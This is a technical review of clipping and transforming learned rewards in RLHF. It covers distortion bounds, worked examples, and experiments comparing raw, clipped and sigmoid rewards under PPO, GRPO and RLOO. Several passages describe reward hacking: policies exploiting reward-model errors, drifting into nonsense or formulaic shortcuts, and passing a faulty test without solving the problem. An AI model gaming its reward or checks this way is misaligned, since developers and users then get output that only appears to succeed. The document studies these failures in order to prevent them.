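B grows with response length because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two tokens at each step, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the developer draws the responses for comparison from the same model at half the usual sampling temperature. The likelier token then has a probability of 0.94. A response containing only the likelier tokens gains 0.163 nats of log-probability per token, so B is about 16 nats for 100 tokens and 163 nats for 1,000. With β = 4.60, β · B is about 75 for 100 tokens and 750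 for 1,000.

A distortion of 750 would guarantee users only 0.13% of the average utility they could have had, which has little practical value. The constant and logarithmic factors could raise or lower this figure. The bound is informative when B is a few nats, which for long texts requires μ and π_ref to be almost identical.

B is also a maximum, so a single response can determine it. The average of ln(μ(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses people see is the KL divergence of μ from π_ref. In the temperature example, it is 81 nats for 1,000 tokens, half of B. If people see one response that the reference policy cannot produce, B is infinite. B covers only the responses to a given prompt. The prompts may also differ between data collection and deployment, and Tang and colleagues treat that mismatch separately from the policy mismatch.

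The lower bound of order β · B is for the worst population of users at a given B, so a large B does not necessarily mean a large loss. For example, if all users agree and the data are unlimited, the fitted reward is correct whatever responses people compare, so mismatch does no harm unless clipping introduces errors into the reward.

### How much mismatch the exponential example needs

In the three-response example by Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve c, but the reference policy almost never produces it. Under a KL budget of ln 2, the RLHF policy then mostly produces b, although a is worth 500 times as much to users. Only c is much more common in the comparisons than under the reference policy, so B is essentially −ln π_ref(c). Neither paper calculates how large B must be in this example, so the figures that follow are independent calculations from the model.

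With β = 10, the loss approaches that factor of 500 as c becomes rarer. It reaches 450 when the reference probability of c is about e^(−770), so B is about 770 nats. The product β · B is then about 7,700, so the example at this β is well within a bound of that order.

Matching the two distributions removes the loss. If μ = π_ref, people mostly compare a directly with b. Response a wins 73% of those comparisons, so its fitted reward is about 1.0 higher than b's. RLHF then comes within 1% of the best possible utility whether the reference probability of c is e^(−10) or e^(−1000). The match need not be close, because b overtakes a only if the two together make up fewer than about one in 10,500 of the responses people see.

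The example also works only if the policy reacts strongly to small differences in reward, because b's reward is only 0.094 higher than a's. The next table shows how the loss depends on the KL penalty weight. In each row, B is large enough that the policy almost never produces c, and the last column compares the RLHF policy with the best policy that is no further from the reference.

| λ | Odds of b against a | B in nats | Best possible utility divided by RLHF's |
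|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 180 | 6.5 |
| 0.02 | 110 | 430 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | 850 | 480 |

Fu and colleagues used penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1, so such a sensitive policy is less far-fetched than the comparisons in this example.

For raw rewards, mismatch does not explain everything, even though a loss that grows exponentially in β would require an exponentially large B under a bound of order β · B. For example, suppose that the majority values a at 1/β, b at 0 and c at 1, while a minority of 10 · e^(−β) values only b. Suppose also that a and b are rare enough in the comparisons for b to have the higher fitted reward, and that the KL budget is still ln 2.

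| β | B in nats | β · B | Best possible utility divided by RLHF's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2.4 million |
| 40 | 4,000 | 160,000 | about 6 × 10^14 |

When β doubles, the mismatch only has to quadruple for the loss to grow more than a hundred-million-fold. In general, it is enough for B to grow like β² for the loss to grow exponentially. So a bound of order β · B cannot hold for raw rewards at every KL strength, even with extra constant or logarithmic factors.

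Either the clipping or the restriction to a representative regime could exclude this case from Oko and colleagues' result. The solutions in the table correspond to penalty weights λ of about 0.018 and 0.0095. At a fixed λ, the same construction causes only a limited loss, however large β becomes. The fitted reward of b never exceeds that of a by more than ln 2, so the odds of b against a are at most 2^(1/λ). If c stays negligible, the loss is also at most this factor, which is 2 at λ = 1. A theorem that leaves out very small penalty weights could therefore avoid the exponential loss without clipping, at least in this family of examples.

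Clipping to a width of β would not avoid it, because the largest gap between fitted rewards is only about 18 in the first row and 38 in the second.

### Where the clipping interval lies

A narrower interval can help, but its position matters as much as its width. In the original example with β = 10, the fitted rewards of b and a are 8.31 and 8.41 below that of c. If the interval extends down from the highest reward, a width of 10 has no effect, while a width of 5 raises the rewards of both a and b to the same floor. The two then stay equally likely, as they are under the reference policy, so users get about half the utility they could have had.

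Suppose the developer measures rewards relative to that of a, a typical output of the reference policy, and clips them to between −5 and 5. Clipping changes only the reward of c, which falls from 8.41 to 5, so a and b are still ranked in the wrong order. The next table gives the best possible utility divided by RLHF's utility under each rule, with a KL budget of ln 2.

| Reference probability of c | Raw rewards | Floor 5 below c | Clipped to within 5 of a |
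|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−10) | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| e^(−100) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| e^(−300) | 23 | 1.9 | 149 |
| e^(−1000) | 496 | 2.0 | 500 |

The second rule makes the distortion worse because, under a fixed budget, the policy depends only on the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Lowering the reward of c makes the mistaken gap between a and b larger relative to the others, so the policy uses more of its budget to produce b in place of a. Under a fixed penalty weight, the cap would leave the odds of b against a unchanged.

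The amount by which clipping changes rewards poorly predicts the harm it does. Tang and colleagues measure the error from clipping in the KL estimate as the average amount cut off for responses from the trained policy. The floor in the three-response example reduces the loss from a factor of 496 to a factor of 2, even though it severely distorts the reward by the same measure. It changes the scores of a and b by more than 3, and the policy almost always produces one of them.

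A floor can also erase a correct distinction. Suppose all users agree and β = 10. The possible responses are an ordinary one with utility 0, a good one with utility 0.4 and an excellent one with utility 1. The reference policy gives the good response probability e^(−10), the excellent one e^(−1000), and the ordinary one the rest. With a KL budget of 10 nats, the best policy is essentially to produce the good response every time, for a utility of 0.4, and RLHF with raw rewards finds it.

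The ordinary, good and excellent responses have true rewards of 0, 4 and 10. A floor 5 below the highest reward gives the ordinary and good responses the same score, so the policy uses all the KL divergence it is allowed to make the excellent response more likely. That response's probability still reaches only about 1%. Users get a utility of about 0.01, when they could have had about 40 times as much. If the excellent response has a reference probability of e^(−2000), that ratio rises to about 80.

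This loss involves no disagreement and does not depend on the comparison distribution. With unlimited data, the fitted rewards are correct even when μ = π_ref, so B can be zero while the ratio grows without limit. Any floor less than β below the highest reward has this weakness, because a good response can always lie beneath it. Oko and colleagues' bound of order β for the matched case therefore cannot hold for such a floor at every KL strength.

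Centring the interval on the average reward of the responses that people compared avoids both problems when the comparison distribution matches the reference policy. In the example where all users agree, the centre is then at the ordinary response. If the interval extends 5 on either side, the clipped rewards are 0, 4 and 5, and the policy still chooses the good response. If instead nearly all comparisons include the excellent response, the centre is near that response's reward and the other two responses get the same clipped reward. The loss is again about a factor of 40 when B is 1,000 and 80 when B is 2,000.

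In the three-response example, the same rule puts the centre near c and ties a with b, for a loss of about 2. Under this rule, then, the loss comes from the mismatch between μ and π_ref. It is proportional to B in one example and disappears when μ = π_ref. This resembles Oko and colleagues' result, but two examples don't prove that the same holds for other populations, and their abstract gives no evidence that they place the interval this way.

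The calculations narrow down what clipping could contribute to a proof. The rewards are finite even without clipping, because Gölz and colleagues work with unlimited data, so every response wins some comparisons against every other. Clipping to a width C keeps each response's probability within a factor of exp(C/λ) of its reference probability, but that alone is not enough. With C = β and λ = 1, the factor is e^β, which is exponential again. A proof that reaches β · B must also use how the fitted rewards depend on the comparisons. The abstract does not specify which step of the proof uses clipping.

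### What the guarantee takes for granted

The model of Gölz and colleagues assumes that all users have the same preference sharpness, β. If β varies, a consistent minority can outvote an erratic majority. Suppose 40% of users have β = 10 and value x 0.3 more than y, while the other 60% have β = 1 and value y 0.3 more than x. Then y has the higher average utility, but x wins 64% of comparisons. Neither more data nor a perfect match between μ and π_ref would correct this.

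Whether x's victory is an error depends on how we interpret sharp choices. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a user's choice depends directly on the difference between two utilities, with no separate sharpness, and some users' utilities can be much larger than others'. A user who chooses more reliably is therefore one who cares more. On that reading, the 40% have preferences ten times as strong as the 60%, and x is the better response for the population. We cannot tell from pairwise choices which reading is right, because only the product of sharpness and utility affects them.

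Differences in sharpness weaken the guarantee for NLHF too, though it survives in a weaker form. For a user with sharpness β_i, the straight-line bound on the win rate becomes

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β_i · u(x)/4 − (σ(β_i) − 1/2) · u(y).

Averaging over users, with the largest sharpness β_max in the first term and the smallest β_min in the second, gives a valid bound for the population. The rest of the proof goes through as before, and NLHF's distortion is at most

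β_max / (4σ(β_min) − 2).

If all users have sharpness β = 10, the bound is 5.0, the same as F(10). If β ranges from 1 to 10 across users, the bound is 10.8. It grows without limit as some users' choices get closer to random.

With a shared β of 4.60, NLHF's distortion is at most 2.34 whatever the mismatch, whereas β · B for RLHF is 46 when B is 10 nats and 460 when B is 100 nats. NLHF uses each pair's win rate and not how often people compared the pair, so with unlimited data the comparison distribution does not affect its result. Halpern and colleagues add that the game with a KL penalty has exactly one equilibrium, so NLHF's guarantee applies to a single policy for any given penalty weight. When μ = π_ref, Oko and colleagues' result reduces RLHF's disadvantage to a constant factor, which makes the average-utility argument for switching to NLHF much weaker.

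Both guarantees also assume that the trained policy can be any distribution within the KL limit, but a neural network may not be able to raise the probability of one response without changing others. This limitation affects the NLHF proof itself, which requires the set of permitted policies to be convex. If two policies are permitted, choosing between them by a coin flip must also be permitted, and a network of fixed size cannot always represent that mixture.

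Unlimited data is the most generous assumption, especially where the mismatch is large. In the three-response example, a and b each make up one in a million of the responses that people see, and RLHF's error depends on a difference of 0.0022 percentage points in how often they beat c. To detect that difference at two standard errors, a developer would need about 3.9 million comparisons of each with c, which would take nearly two trillion comparisons in total for one prompt. With any realistic number, chance would decide which of a and b had the higher reward. Most likely neither would beat c in the data, and their fitted rewards would then be infinitely far below c's.

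NLHF would need even more data to do better. It relies on direct comparisons between a and b, which make up two in every trillion comparisons. About 19 of them would establish with the same margin that a wins more often than b, but collecting that many would take more than nine trillion comparisons in total.

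## Experiments that compare clipped, transformed and raw rewards

Fu and colleagues trained a language model with PPO for one epoch and compared it with the model it started from. At the end of the epoch, it won 0.1% of comparisons when trained on raw rewards, 71% with a sigmoid of the centred reward, and none with a hard clip. At their best points in training, all three versions won about 70%. The choice of transform therefore affected how long the policy stayed good, but had no clear effect on its peak win rate.

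### A full epoch of training

These figures are for Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples from the preference dataset Ultrafeedback-Binarized. Fu and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B and used a second dataset, HH-RLHF. They built the reward model from the same base model as the policy, and its accuracy on held-out preferences was about 70%. The KL penalty weight λ was 0.005. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the policy's responses with those of the starting model, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

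Fu and colleagues propose that the reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), follows both principles by using σ(c), the sigmoid of the centred reward. They compared it with the raw reward and several other transforms, including standardisation by the running mean and standard deviation, and min-max scaling by the running extremes.

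For the clipping baseline, Fu and colleagues report only one width, one running standard deviation either side of the running mean. They did tune the training settings to make the learned reward grow continuously, which also tends to cause reward hacking.

The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

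| Reward | Win rate, end of epoch | Win rate, best checkpoint | MT-Bench, end of epoch | MT-Bench, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 70.5% | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 69.9% | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 70.6% | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 69.0% | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The starting model scores 50% and 4.6. Fu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its win rate on a separate test set, which explains how PAR's last checkpoint scored 1.4 points higher than its "best" one. Differences of that size are probably noise, and the best checkpoints are only about 3 points apart.

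The policies that failed had failed completely by the end of the epoch. For example, when asked for an outline of a presentation about chip design in aerospace, the policy trained on raw rewards wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". Quality began to collapse with the raw, standardised, clipped and log-sigmoid rewards once the average learned reward reached about 6. PAR and min-max scaling kept the average reward below that level.

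The clipping interval moved with the running mean, so its failure is weak evidence about how a fixed cap would perform. In separate runs, Fu and colleagues imposed fixed caps, such as 5, and found less hacking when the cap was lower. But they did not centre the rewards in those runs or include the runs in their benchmark results.

A developer who can recognise the best checkpoint gains little from any of these transforms. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests early stopping with Llama2-7B, using an automatic signal of reward hacking to decide when to stop. With an ordinary reward model, early stopping gave a higher win rate than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. Fu and colleagues describe PAR's benefit as a wider window in which to stop training.

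### How much of the gain is a heavier KL penalty

The result for min-max scaling suggests that much of PAR's advantage at the end of the epoch comes from the scale of the reward. Min-max scaling with fixed extremes has the same effect as a heavier KL penalty. If the extremes are 20 apart, a λ of 0.005 acts like a λ of 0.1, which may be enough to explain the rise from 0.1% to 67%. Standardising is also linear, but it divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the full range, so the penalty stays light. In another set of runs with the raw reward, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

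The policy collapsed even with standardised rewards, which are small. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that large rewards cause harm through the critic, by making its value estimates less accurate. But min-max rewards vary even less than standardised ones, so the critic could still be part of the explanation.

Differences in reward scale do not fully explain the results. The policy trained with PAR had a higher win rate than the one trained on the raw reward with λ = 0.1, although their learned rewards were similar. During a second epoch of training, the min-max policy deteriorated but the PAR policy did not. One difference is that PAR's sigmoid makes the KL penalty heavier as a response's reward rises.

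Suppose a small change to the policy raises the raw reward of its responses but also increases the divergence. If the transform has slope s at that reward, the change is worthwhile only if it adds at least λ/s of raw reward per nat of divergence. So λ/s is the penalty weight that would have the same effect with the raw reward. The next table gives λ/s for λ = 0.005, calculated from the formulas. Its last column is for σ(3(c − 3)), a sigmoid that Fu and colleagues designed to start slowly.

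| Centred reward c | Raw | PAR | Log-sigmoid, same reference | Log-sigmoid, reference 2 higher | Slow-start sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 13.5 |

PAR is at least four times as restrictive as the raw reward from the start, and 400 times as restrictive at a centred reward of 6. Comparing the two at the same nominal λ therefore also compares a strong KL penalty with a very weak one. A fair test would tune λ separately for each transform, or compare policies at the same divergence.

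The table also suggests why the log-sigmoid policy declined late in training and the PAR policy did not. The two functions restrain high rewards almost equally if they are centred at the same reward. But Fu and colleagues centred the log-sigmoid at the 85th percentile of the reference rewards, about one standard deviation above their mean. If that standard deviation is 2, the log-sigmoid restrains a response at c = 4 about one-seventh as much as PAR does. The difference in results may therefore be due mostly to where each function was centred rather than to its shape.

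The slow-start sigmoid is the study's best test of how the curve's shape matters, because it has the same range as PAR and also uses centred rewards. It gave lower win rates early on and reward hacking later. It offers almost no incentive to improve at c = 0 and is steepest at c = 3, so it encourages the policy to move into a region where the reward model is less reliable. Bounding the reward between 0 and 1 was therefore not enough to prevent hacking, because it also mattered where the curve flattened.

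Centring mattered as well. Every sigmoid-like function that Fu and colleagues tried did better on centred rewards than on uncentred ones.

Fu and colleagues' calibration results suggest where a fixed cap might go. The reward model's predicted preference for the policy over the reference agreed well with DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to an average of about 0.8, beyond which the win rate fell. If all responses had the same centred reward, 0.8 would correspond to c = 1.39. A hard cap near that value would be the obvious alternative to PAR, but they do not report testing one.

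### Quality at the same divergence

Wang and colleagues had already compared raw rewards with the log-sigmoid of centred rewards in 2024, and their design controls better for reward scale. They trained policies at many values of λ and plotted quality against KL divergence. Comparing policies at equal divergence prevents a transform from looking better simply because it acts as a heavier penalty.

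The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and the reward models were versions of T5-base with 220 million parameters. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's datasets of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. They fitted the reward models on half of each dataset and trained policies on the other half. Each PPO run lasted 20,000 steps, which they found sufficient for convergence.

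The experiments used two judges: T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference dataset, and a medium-sized PaLM 2 model prompted to choose the better response. Under both judges, the log-sigmoid had a higher win rate than the raw reward at every level of divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. T5-XXL may share errors with the training reward because both learned from the same people's choices. PaLM 2 had no such link to the reward model, although it belongs to the same family as the policy.

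The policies trained on raw rewards also relied more on shortcuts. When trained for helpfulness, they wrote more of their answers as lists. When trained for harmlessness, they often told users to talk to a therapist, doctor or lawyer, and this advice had become a dominant theme at a divergence of about 14 nats. The log-sigmoid transformation substantially reduced both shortcuts.

Subtracting a reference reward from the raw reward had no effect on its own, as the theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid without this centring did worse than the raw reward. Fu and colleagues later got a similar result with the sigmoid, so there is evidence from two studies, with different models and judges, that a non-linear transform needs a sensible zero point.

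Part of the gain may come from how the policy spreads its divergence over prompts. With the log-sigmoid, the policy gains little by improving responses that already score well, so more of the divergence goes to prompts where responses score badly. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid policy had fewer very high rewards and fewer very low ones at about the same average divergence. An analysis of one prompt at a time cannot capture this benefit.

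Wang and colleagues' experiment does not separate the effect of the upper bound from the effect of the smooth curve. A hard clip, min(c, 0), would leave the centred reward c unchanged below the reference and set it to zero above. It differs from the log-sigmoid by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If it performed as well, smoothness would matter little, but they do not report testing it.

When Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, the log-sigmoid transform also improved best-of-N sampling. With a single reward, a strictly increasing transform cannot change which response best-of-N picks, so the gain must come from how the transformed rewards add up. The gain appeared even at low divergence, where they saw little reward hacking. At high divergence, the raw rewards were also hacked, and the gain was much larger.

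### Flattening high rewards and stressing low ones

Flattening helped less in a later study of combined rewards. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a curve from economics in which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. They left the helpfulness reward unchanged. For harmlessness, they replaced any reward r above 0 with ln(1 + r) and doubled any reward below 0. The logarithm has no upper limit, so they tested flattening without a bound.

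They trained Gemma 2B with a simple policy-gradient algorithm and λ = 0.2, and also used Gemma 2B for both reward models. The data were again the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Prompted language models compared the results with those of a policy trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. The next table gives each version's win rate, counting a tie as half a win.

| Harmlessness reward | More harmless | More helpful |
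|---|---|---|
| Doubled below 0, logarithm above 0 | 61% | 52% |
| Doubled below 0 only | 57% | 59% |
| Logarithm above 0 only | 57% | 27% |

Removing the logarithm lowered harmlessness by 4 points and raised helpfulness by 7, so flattening high rewards brought no overall benefit. With the logarithm alone, the policy learned to avoid answering and became much less helpful. Most of the improvement came from doubling the low rewards, which largely amounts to giving harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness and the KL penalty. The threshold was 0 for every prompt, without the centring that Wang and colleagues had found essential, and this may also have limited how much flattening could help.

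Another of their results casts doubt on even the main gain. Some of the settings they tried only added a constant to the helpfulness reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With 3 added, the new policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that were not ties and 52% of the helpfulness ones, exactly the same as with the proposed method. With 5 added, it won 47% and 57%. The constant may have affected training through the estimate of future reward that the algorithm uses as a baseline, or the runs may have differed by chance. Either way, an improvement of this size in one run is weak evidence for a transform.

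### Algorithms that rescale the reward

GRPO complicates these comparisons because it standardises rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group has no effect. With GRPO, Fu and colleagues found PAR only slightly better than the raw reward, late in training. The standardisation may also explain why they saw no reward hacking with GRPO. They used groups of five, in which no response can have an advantage above 2. If four of the responses tie, the fifth gets the same advantage whether its raw reward is 10 or 10,000 higher.

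The same step can undo a smooth bound. Suppose the five responses have centred rewards of 5, 5.25, 5.5, 5.75 and 6. A sigmoid maps these to values between 0.993 and 0.998, which would leave the policy almost nothing to gain under PPO. GRPO spreads them out again, so the best response gets an advantage of 1.24, compared with 1.41 for the raw reward. A hard cap at 5 would tie all five responses and leave them with no advantage. Clipping and smooth transforms therefore behave differently under GRPO, and results for one do not carry over to the other.

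*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) documents a severe case of this stretching, in which language-model agents collapsed when they received an additional, bounded reward for making predictions. The bonus dominated the update despite its bound, because standardising cancels the small coefficient meant to keep the bonus minor when it accounts for most of the variation within a group. Advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, which is possible because the algorithm pooled many steps in each group.

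In *SHIFT* (2026), by contrast, a sigmoid stalled the video model's learning. The method subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the spread, so the advantages were close to zero once rewards reached the flat part of the sigmoid. Raw scores worked better, with the advantages clipped for stability. The sigmoid was not centred on a reference, and it shrank the learning signal as well as bounding it. The result fits the earlier evidence that uncentred sigmoids do badly and does not contradict PAR.

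GRPO does not always prevent hacking either. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies the hacking of learned rewards under GRPO, using models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and finds that hacking is less common when the reward model is stronger. The study doesn't test clipping, but its design would suit such a test because it searches for the best strength of each regularisation method at each model size. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it also runs the whole pipeline three times, including supervised fine-tuning and reward model training.

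Replacing rewards with ranks removes even more information than clipping does. *GOPO* (2026) uses only the order of the responses in a group, so a top response counts the same even if its reward is an outlier. It trains Qwen3-4B on UltraChat with a Skywork reward model. By step 175, the policy had reached the learned reward that ordinary GRPO reached at the end of training, and its responses won 52% of comparisons with those of the final GRPO policy. The sizes of the reward gaps seem to have contributed little here. However, the gain was mainly in speed, and the comparison of learned rewards uses the same kind of score that the policies were trained to raise.

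### Tests that change only the clip

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) come closest to a controlled test of the clipping width in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use worked solutions to train a classifier to tell good reasoning from bad, and use its unbounded log-odds as the reward for training a reasoning model with GRPO. In one experiment they changed only the interval to which they clipped this reward. The model solved between 52% and 58% of problems at its first attempt, depending on the interval, and 58% without clipping. They call clipping a secondary design choice.

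There is no sign in this study that clipping helped. The grading is as independent as it could be, since an answer is either correct or not. The 95% confidence intervals in the main results extend about 2 points either way, so a 6-point gap is more than sampling error on the test questions, but it could still reflect variation between training runs.

This does not settle the question for models trained on human preferences. Fanconi and colleagues keep retraining the classifier on the policy's latest outputs, so it can learn to reject outputs that exploit its errors. In ordinary RLHF the reward model usually stays fixed, so the policy can keep exploiting its errors. Fanconi and colleagues also average the reward over all tokens in a response and then standardise it within the group, and both steps limit the influence of an extreme score.

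*ConfClip* (2025) multiplies the reward for a right or wrong answer by a measure of the model's confidence. Without clipping, the model produced only wrong answers after a few steps, and its confidence in them was several orders of magnitude lower. *ConfClip* attributes this to the normalised rewards, which penalise a wrong answer less if the model gives it with low confidence. The clip fixes a flaw in this particular formula. The reward was not learned from preferences, so the collapse is not evidence about errors in a reward model.

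*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies a cap on sample weights. Its method trains the policy on sampled responses and gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. The cap limits how much the policy learns from each sample but leaves the reward unbounded. A cap of 20 worked best, which suggests that a limit on outliers can be too loose or too tight. If the weight is the exponential of a scaled advantage, as in earlier work that used the same cap, a cap of 20 is equivalent to capping the scaled advantage at about 3.

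None of these experiments compares hard clips of several widths at the same KL divergence while keeping a preference-trained reward model fixed and centring its scores. That comparison is needed to tell how much the bound contributes by itself. Adding a smooth transform at the same reference and divergence would also show whether the shape of the curve matters.

### Win rates and average utility

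No experiment described here measures distortion. A win rate measures how often a judge prefers one policy's responses to another's, while distortion depends on how much each user values them. A new policy can therefore win most comparisons and still lower average utility. For example, this happens if the preference sharpness β is 10 and the new policy's responses are worth 0.25 more than the old ones to 76% of users and 1 less to the other 24%. If the users themselves were the judges, the new policy would win 70% of comparisons, about the same as the best checkpoints of Fu and colleagues, but average utility would fall by 0.05.

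Using a single language model as the judge widens the gap, because it applies one standard to every response. It can detect when a policy starts writing nonsense, since nearly every user would agree that it is nonsense, but not when the policy serves a majority slightly better and a minority much worse.

To measure distortion, researchers would need each user's ratings and the best policy that the KL budget allows. Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning with such ratings for four coffees, and with only four options the best policy is quick to calculate. Researchers could simulate comparisons from these ratings, fit a Bradley–Terry reward to them and clip the reward at several widths without training a language model. They could also vary how often each pair of coffees is compared, to test whether clipping limits the harm from a mismatch between the comparison distribution and the reference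 policy.

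## When rewards can be left unclipped

Widely used training libraries differ in whether they clip rewards by default. OpenRLHF 0.10.2 clamps raw rewards to between −10 and 10 by default, according to its *RL Training Guide*. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, which implements REINFORCE leave-one-out, has a setting for a clipping range but leaves it off by default. The settings in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* include no reward clip. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, the reference page for its GRPO code, describes clamping as part of an optional rescaling step, with a default range of 0 to 1.

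The clip at ±10 does little except catch extreme scores. If rewards are centred on a reference response, a response with a reward of 10 wins 99.995% of comparisons against that reference. OpenRLHF sets the KL penalty weight λ to 0.01 by default, so an interval of width 20 allows a response's probability to grow by a factor of up to e^2000. NVIDIA's range of 0 to 1 is much stricter. If learned rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, clamping them to this range changes about two thirds of them. The range suits scores that already lie between 0 and 1, but a developer with a preference-trained reward model would have to widen it.

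Default settings are weak evidence of what the large laboratories do, since those laboratories can change any setting or write their own code. One documented case needs no clip. According to a reasoning recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, R1-Zero, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, used rule-based rewards. The recipe itself rewards correct answers and correct formatting, with λ = 0.001. This case is not evidence of how laboratories treat rewards learned from human preferences.

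### Rewards that are bounded by construction

A check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no outliers, so clipping its rewards to any interval that contains 0 and 1 changes nothing.

Such a reward also limits how far the optimal policy moves from the reference policy. As λ falls to zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to responses that pass, so its KL divergence from the reference policy never exceeds ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's pass rate. For a pass rate of 5%, the limit is about 3 nats.

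Reward hacking is still possible if the check is faulty. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and passes a badly written test without solving the problem nine times in 1,000. With a very small λ, the optimal policy exploits the test 90% of the time. Both kinds of response get a reward of 1, so clipping cannot separate them, and the developer has to fix the test.

Some rewards computed by a program have looser bounds. One example function in Hugging Face's documentation returns the number of tokens in the response, so the reward is limited only by the maximum response length, which is 256 tokens by default.

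### Outliers within a group

Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, no response in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for 16 responses. An outlier can still make the differences between the other responses' advantages very small.

Suppose that 15 responses have rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sixteenth has a mistaken reward of 100.

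| | Outlier's advantage | Difference in advantage per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 3.87 | 0.04 |
| Clipped at 5 | 3.02 | 0.65 |

The clip lowers the outlier's advantage by only a fifth, but it makes the differences among the other 15 responses count about 16 times as much. Group normalisation therefore replaces part of what a clip does. If outliers are rare, leaving rewards unclipped does little harm because most groups contain no outliers.

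RLOO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so an outlier reward is not scaled down. Hugging Face's RLOO trainer samples two responses per prompt by default and does not normalise advantages. If one response has a mistaken reward of 1,000 and the other has 0, their advantages are 1,000 and −1,000. In a batch of 512 pairs where the two rewards normally differ by about 1, the absolute advantages in this pair add up to more than those in all the other pairs combined. Clipping rewards at 10 would reduce the pair's share of the total to about 2%.

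### When a clip is idle

Clipping affects training only through the responses whose rewards it changes, so if every response the policy samples has a reward inside the interval, training is the same with or without the clip.

A small KL divergence makes it more likely that clipping has no effect, but does not ensure it. A response with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy can still reach 1.2% at a divergence of 0.1 nats. At low divergence, clipping has no effect only if rewards outside the interval are rare and not so large that training makes them much more common. This is roughly the case when rewards have light tails.

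Stopping training early also gives the policy less time to reach extreme rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training for only a few epochs as common practice, since the true reward can eventually fall. Early stopping can replace clipping if the developer can reliably tell when reward hacking has begun.

Regularising the reward model can also make a clip unnecessary. Suppose that y wins all ten of its comparisons with z, so the fitted gap d is infinite without a penalty. Subtracting 0.05 · d² from the log-likelihood makes the best gap 3.36. If y had won its only comparison with z, the gap would be infinite without the penalty and 1.63 with it. A cap would reduce both infinite gaps to the same number, whereas the penalty leaves a larger gap where there is more evidence. But a penalty on the gaps in the training data does not bound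 a neural network's scores for texts unlike any in the data. Bounding the scores for every text requires a bounded output, such as a final sigmoid.

### Logging the share of clipped rewards

A developer can check whether a clip matters by counting how many raw rewards fall outside the clipping interval. Even when training uses raw rewards, this count shows how many of them a clip would have changed.

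In the following example, centred rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy with a standard deviation of 2, and the cap is 10. Training on raw rewards raises the average reward to 2 · √(2τ) at a divergence of τ nats and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The step numbers are invented, and the other columns follow from the formula. The last column uses a batch of 1,024 responses, as in OpenRLHF's example command.

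| Step | KL in nats | Average reward | Share above 10 | Responses above 10 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 500 | 2 | 4 | 0.13% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 6 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 8 | 16% | 162 |

At step 100, the clip would change about one response in every 31 batches. At step 2,000, it would change one response in six. A developer who sees no effect in a 100-step test therefore can't conclude that the clip will have none later. The effect is also hard to see in the average reward, which clipping lowers only from 8 to 7.83 at step 2,000.

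Both libraries let a custom reward function record extra numbers, so a developer can wrap the reward model in one and log the share there. Hugging Face's built-in metrics with "clip" in their names instead measure how many responses reached the length limit and how often the limit on policy ratios applied.

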